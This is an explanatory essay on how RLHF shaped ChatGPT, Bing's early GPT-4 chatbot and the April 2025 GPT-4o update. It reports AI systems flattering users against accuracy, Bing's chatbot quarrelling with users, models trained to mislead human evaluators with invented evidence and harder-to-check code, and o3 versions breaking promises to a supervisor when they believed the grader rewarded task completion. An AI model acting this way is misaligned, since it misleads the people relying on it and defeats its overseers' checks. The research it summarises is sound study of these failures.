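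This procedure let the model practice in conversations that contained its own earlier messages. If the chatbot misread a request in its first message, trainers ranking alternatives for its second could favor one that admitted the mistake. But they ranked one message at a time, and a clarifying question can look less helpful than a confident guess, even if the question would lead to a better conversation. This may be partly why ChatGPT usually guessed what ambiguous requests meant, a fault OpenAI admitted in the post.

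The post compares the two models on a request to describe Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be here. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then described an imagined visit.

In another sample, a user pasted some code and asked how to fix it. ChatGPT asked what the code was meant to do and whether there was more of it. After the user answered, ChatGPT suggested that the code never closed a channel, which is a connection between parts of a program, but the second statement in the code already arranged to close it. OpenAI warned in the same post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers, and this seems to be one.

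### Why chat was easier to teach

Schulman thought chat was a better-defined task than following instructions. He told Patel that the earlier task was "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way", which confused both the model and the people labeling its answers. With chat, people already had an idea of how a helpful robot should behave. He said this gave the model a more coherent personality and made sensible behavior easier to get.

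Someone judging completions of the prompt "My landlord has kept my deposit" might want the next line of a complaint letter or a story, or might want advice. In a chat window, the same words are a message from a person with a problem, and most labelers would expect the assistant to help.

If chat made labelers agree more, the reward model would have had a stronger training signal. Suppose labelers split 60 to 40 between two answers that the starting model is equally likely to give. The best-fitting reward gap is 0.41, and with the KL coefficient β at 0.5, the ideal policy gives the preferred answer 2.25 times as often as the other. If they split 80 to 20, the gap is 1.39 and the ratio rises to 16. OpenAI has not published agreement rates for ChatGPT's trainers, so outsiders cannot check how large this effect was.

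Playing an assistant also led the model to make mistakes, such as claiming that it had sent an email or could call an Uber. Training on about 30 examples largely fixed this. Schulman did not say how the team trained on them, but they sound like supervised examples, so the improvement may not have come from RLHF.

RLHF left clearer traces in the model's style. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of ChatGPT's makers for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review. One of them, Jan Leike, said that nobody had explicitly put in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", which ChatGPT used constantly, but that human raters had ranked it highly. OpenAI listed wordiness and the overuse of such phrases as faults, and blamed them on reward overoptimization and on trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

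Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that training on human preferences had also taught ChatGPT to refuse many requests. Users soon found ways around these refusals, and the team added successful attacks to its training and testing data.

### A research preview

Schulman told Manke that nobody at OpenAI was especially excited about ChatGPT, because the company already had GPT-4. He had tested the chatbot on 30 or 40 friends and family members, who "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it."

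The team considered releasing a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, according to techyes (2024), but Schulman argued for a broad one. Some people wanted to wait and build the product on GPT-4. Chatbots also had a poor record, and Facebook had just taken its Galactica bot offline after it generated false research.

Murati told a16z that OpenAI released ChatGPT partly because of GPT-4. The company had decided to spend six months on GPT-4's alignment and safety, and it wanted researchers to try a dialogue model and give feedback that would help with that work. The week before the launch, OpenAI worried that ChatGPT wasn't good enough.

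OpenAI judged ChatGPT's safety against that of models already public. Schulman told Heaven that his team's biggest concern was invented facts, but InstructGPT and other public models had the same problem. Limited tests suggested that ChatGPT was a bit more factual and safer than those models, so OpenAI released it.

OpenAI employees who knew about the launch placed bets on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a report quoted by the blogger Willison (2023). Brockman announced that it had reached a million users within five days. The online guide *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* cites estimates of 100 million monthly users in January 2023, from the bank UBS, and 10 million daily users, from the investment firm Ark Invest. These outside estimates are compatible because many people would not have used ChatGPT every day.

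Schulman told Heaven he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the general public. Leike said he would love to know what was driving its success, and that "honestly, we don't understand."

### Why it caught on

OpenAI had released two other models based on GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT, and comparing them narrows down the possible causes.

| Model | RLHF with PPO | Dialogue training | Access |
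|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | No | None reported | API |
| text-davinci-003, November 28, 2022 | Yes | None reported | API |
| ChatGPT, November 30, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Free website |

A stronger base model cannot explain the timing. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Schulman said ChatGPT's scores on standard benchmarks were similar to those of the earlier models. GPT-3.5 was probably necessary for ChatGPT, but API users already had it.

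RLHF alone does not explain the excitement over ChatGPT, because text-davinci-003 had also been trained with PPO and caused nothing comparable. Schulman told Patel that an instruction-following model trained with reinforcement learning and released shortly before ChatGPT, which must be text-davinci-003, would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT with a chat wrapper. The earlier model was good at writing and poetry, but not as good as ChatGPT at getting facts right or recognizing its own limitations.

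ChatGPT differed from text-davinci-003 in its dialogue training, its chat interface and its free access. Liam Fedus, who worked on the model, told Heaven that the conversational data had made a big difference. Schulman said that ChatGPT inferred what people wanted more easily, and that users could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it. A chat user who gets a poor answer can explain the problem in the next message, which makes a model more useful even if its error rate stays the same.

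Murati put more weight on access. She told a16z that the API models and ChatGPT were fundamentally the same technology, with perhaps a small difference in RLHF, but people's reactions were totally different. Free access made it easy for a million people to try ChatGPT, but it does not explain why they kept using it when, as Fedus recalled, so many earlier attempts at a general-purpose chatbot had failed.

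Schulman gave Manke several reasons for ChatGPT's popularity. It was easier to use than other models of similar quality. It also made things up less often, and may have been "slightly above threshold" on accuracy. If people give up on a chatbot that is wrong too often, even a small improvement in accuracy could greatly increase the number who keep using it. Users also showed one another what they had done with ChatGPT, which taught newcomers how to use it and could have turned a modest improvement into a craze.

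OpenAI changed the training, the interface and the price at the same time, so how much each contributed to ChatGPT's success cannot be measured exactly. RLHF most plausibly affected how ChatGPT behaved within a conversation, including how it refused requests and questioned false premises. OpenAI credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful answers, though it gave no figures. The free website probably did more to attract the large audience, since developers had been paying for a similar model without much public notice.

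### Bing's early version of GPT-4

The public first used GPT-4 through Microsoft's Bing chatbot. OpenAI had shown Microsoft its next model in the summer of 2022, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*, and Microsoft decided to build it into Bing. The chatbot launched on February 7, 2023. Microsoft did not confirm which model it used until the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, when it told users that they had been talking to an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, GeekWire reported.

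By then the chatbot, code-named Sydney, had become known for quarreling with users. Fortune (2023) described its "dark exchanges" that February and apparent misbehavior the previous November, when Microsoft was still testing it.

Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, explained on Twitter that most people exchanged only one to three messages with the chatbot, but some kept writing rude or strange things for many turns. In those long conversations, he said, the model stopped distinguishing its own messages from the user's and began to predict the user's next message instead of replying. If the conversation so far was an argument, the model continued it.

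This is how a base model behaves, and it is also a case of compounding error, since each hostile message made another more likely. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, which stopped them before they drifted far. Parakhin called this the fastest fix but not the best.

Accounts conflict on how the model was post-trained. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering work on responsible AI, described fine-tuning, simulated conversations with hostile users, and automatic classification of the replies, but did not mention RLHF. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot built on a version of GPT-4 without further training, saying it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. Some outside observers concluded that Microsoft had skipped RLHF.

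The New Yorker, however, reported that Microsoft did use RLHF, with hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of answers. According to Heaven, OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that Bing's model incorporated "advancements from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5", but this is too vague to show whether Microsoft used RLHF. The accounts would be consistent if Microsoft did most of its RLHF after the troubled launch. Parakhin mentioned "RLHFed models" in early March, when Bing introduced a choice of conversation styles, though he did not say whether they were new.

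Bing's chatbot had a chat interface and a stronger base model than ChatGPT, but these were not enough to make it a dependable assistant, whatever training it had received. ChatGPT rarely got into arguments the way Bing's chatbot did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because Bing also inserted live search results into the model's context and Microsoft had written its own instructions for the chatbot, either of which could have affected its behavior.

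### GPT-4 in ChatGPT

OpenAI added GPT-4 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers on March 14, 2023. Kahn (2023), who covered the launch for Fortune, asked several of the model's makers why it invented fewer facts than GPT-3.5. OpenAI said GPT-4 was 40% more likely to give a factual answer.

OpenAI researchers attributed GPT-4's improvement to more than RLHF. Jakub Pachocki, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed to the model's greater size and the larger amount of pretraining data. Ryan Lowe, who co-led the alignment team, described about six months of fine-tuning, which included RLHF. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on more examples of accurate answers and on simulated conversations that GPT-4 itself had written. Subscribers who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 got all of these improvements at once.

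ChatGPT was originally made by applying RLHF to a GPT-3.5 model. The claim that it came from RLHF on GPT-4 fits only the paid version from March 2023 onward, when ChatGPT was already famous.

Lowe told Kahn that part of the feedback OpenAI used to refine GPT-4 came from the experience of ChatGPT's users. Murati had hoped for this kind of help when OpenAI released the chatbot, but she had expected it to come from researchers.

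## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when pleasing users made answers worse

Two years after GPT-4 joined ChatGPT, OpenAI was using its users' reactions directly as a reward. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4 that it had added to ChatGPT in May 2024. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

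### What the update changed

OpenAI described the failure in two reports. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that each major update to GPT-4o involved new post-training, which ended with reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These signals measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's rules for model behavior, and whether users liked it.

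The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not disclose what that signal measured.

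Adding a reward can have this effect even if the original signal still favors the correct answer. Suppose an agreeable but wrong answer scores 0.5 points lower than a correction on the primary signal and 1 point higher on users' ratings. If the ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the wrong answer scores 0.35 points lower overall. If they make up 40%, it scores 0.1 points higher, so training favors it. OpenAI published no such weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

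In the first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who asks whether to quit a job can give an encouraging answer a thumbs-up long before learning whether the advice was good.

### Why the tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A model that had learned to earn users' approval would do well on these measures, so the A/B tests were a poor check on the reward used in training.

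Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the numbers were good, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

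By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI reduced the worst effects by changing the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI promised that behavior problems, including sycophancy and deception, could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. In its first report, it had said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback and let users choose among several default personalities. Willison (2025) had found that report thin but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

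### How training amplifies a slight preference

RLHF can make agreement common even if raters prefer it only slightly. Suppose 52% of them prefer an answer that goes along with a user's mistake to one that corrects it. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of 0.08. If the starting model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, the optimal policy does so 23% of the time with the KL coefficient β at 0.5, 36% with β at 0.1, and 93% with β at 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT. PPO doesn't fully reach the optimal policy, but it moves the model toward it.

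Real answers vary in quality, so some agreeing answers will score far above others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that agreement on a prompt becomes more common exactly when the average of

exp(reward / β)

is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones. When training is weak, this nearly amounts to comparing average rewards. When it is strong, the few highest-scoring answers dominate.

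The two can give opposite results. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% are persuasive enough to score 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3. With β at 5, the ideal policy agrees with the user less often than the starting model did. With β at 0.5, its odds of agreeing are 5.6 times the starting model's. A developer who tested only lightly trained models, as in the first case, could conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

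Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score agreement higher than correction. For each question in a set that included a user's false belief, they had a language model write 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling with a reward model produced more sycophancy on those prompts and less on the others. So whether preference training makes a model more sycophantic depends on which answers the reward model scores higher.

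They suggest that one reason raters might favor agreement is that people who share the user's misconception will prefer an answer that confirms it. They therefore expect the bias to be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Nobody has tested this conjecture, but thumbs-up ratings meet that condition, because ChatGPT's users rate replies to their own prompts. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers mostly judged replies to prompts other people had written.

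### How often raters preferred flattery

Researchers had found this bias in human comparisons well before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and used logistic regression to predict people's choices from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though being more truthful also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

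In another experiment, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and compared three kinds of reply to a user who stated one: a sycophantic reply, a bare correction, and a correction that explained the mistake. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it did the reverse 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

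These figures apply to unusually persuasive flattery, because the researchers used a reward model to pick each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts. The 95% also partly reflects a preference for fuller answers, since the bare corrections gave no details. The 45% is more telling because, even when the truthful answer came with an explanation, the truthful and sycophantic replies each got the higher reward about half the time on the questions where a user most needs correcting.

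Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise writing that the user claimed to like and to repeat the user's mistakes about who had written a poem. But using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured. The model was also already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

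Yao, Parihar and colleagues traced that contribution more closely in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), testing 13 versions of open models from five families, from base models to finished assistants. Every base model already shifted toward a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. But base models mostly kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model, even versions whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, so RLHF cannot be the only cause.

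In 2023 tests by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 was the least affected of five assistants when a user suggested a wrong answer. Such suggestions lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 by up to 27%.

### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

A rater who prefers flattery may still recognize the truth when asked to look for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied people who were trying to find errors and were paid more for correct judgments.

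In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena. In the second task, another model of the same size wrote programs. Few human ratings of programs were available, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, which resembled how the evaluators checked code.

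The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew which version of the model had produced the output. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their output more often. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong output, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

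| Task and reward | Wrong output accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used all three minutes on the questions before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. In each of the three setups, at least 71% of evaluators made more errors when judging the trained model.

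Wen and colleagues compared the model's arguments before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start by supporting A and end by supporting B, which revealed that something was wrong. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were subtler. The model also invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics about the economic benefits of free academic journals. The programs it wrote after training were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote while failing many of the official ones.

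This complicates the case for using RLHF to fix incoherent long answers. Coherence makes a correct answer more useful, but it also removes one of the easiest signs that an answer is wrong, so raters who reward consistency cannot be sure they are also rewarding accuracy.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. A typical reader needs around 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, which is about 3,750 words, so nobody could check an argument against the whole text in three minutes. But commercial raters also have limited time, and the longer an answer is, the more of it they have to accept without checking. The models were also much smaller than GPT-4, so the figures do not show how often GPT-4's raters accepted mistakes.

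### The loss of variety

Preference training can also make a model's answers more alike, even when each one is good. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models at different stages of post-training. Models trained with RLHF handled requests unlike their training data better than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but their output was less varied. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a model keeps giving the same few answers. For example, someone who asks several times for a joke about coffee may get the same one each time.

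A reward that scores each answer separately contains nothing that favors variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters make the problem worse because people tend to like familiar text. They write the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log p_start(answer)

where α measures the taste for text that the starting model finds likely. Putting this into the formula for the ideal policy gives

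p_best(answer) = p_start(answer)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β) / Z

Among equally good answers, RLHF then works like the power sampling described earlier. Suppose a model knows four equally funny jokes and tells them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. With α and β both at 0.5, the exponent is 2, and the most common joke rises to 53% while the rarest falls to 3%. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the most common joke to 84%. The same sharpening that damaged GPT-4's calibration makes the model repeat the same joke more often.

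To test for this taste, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct and found that the more typical answer tended to get a higher score for helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. These values cannot be used directly in the formula above, because the researchers measured the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Typical text may also be clearer, so the raters may have been partly rewarding clarity.

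Their remedy is to ask for several answers along with their probabilities, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as the output from a direct request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. So the trained models could still produce the less typical answers. But the probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or slightly worse.

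Supervised fine-tuning also reduces variety, so RLHF causes only part of the loss. But the finding makes Brockman's memory of a more creative early GPT-4 more plausible. *PRISM* (2026) reports that post-trained models still show mode collapse, which now hinders further reinforcement learning because a model that keeps trying the same solution rarely discovers a better one.

### Changing the reward

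OpenAI's defenders can point out that its primary reward signal had limited GPT-4o's sycophancy before the update. They can argue that the company chose a bad mixture of rewards and that a better one would solve the problem.

Some experiments support this. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before the conversations given to Claude 2's reward model, it selected less sycophantic replies. Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their output was actually correct, and those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example with 52% of raters favoring agreement, the penalty is 0.08 points, just enough to cancel the gap. Applying it requires a program that detects when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees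 with them, and the model being trained may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

OpenAI used a similar approach for GPT-5, scoring responses for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward in training, according to the model's system card (August 2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI designed both the reward and the tests, so both may miss the same subtle kinds of flattery. Even so, these results are good evidence that developers can train away much of a model's sycophancy once they measure it.

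Even with a better reward, it is uncertain what the model will learn from it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models learn to do whatever they believe the grader, the automated process that scores their output, will score highly. The study used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training.

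The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task and had it promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, though it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

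| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second honesty test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. On neutral questions of coding style, the later versions also matched the grader's preference more often on average, though the trend was weak or mixed on some tasks. The late version was very honest when it expected the grader to favor honesty, so rewarding honesty would appear to work. But that honesty might not last if the model expected a different grader or none.

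This research was about reinforcement learning on o3, not RLHF on GPT-4, and it does not show that GPT-4 or GPT-4o reasoned about its graders. A model can become sycophantic because agreeable answers earned more reward, even if it has no information about who is rating it.
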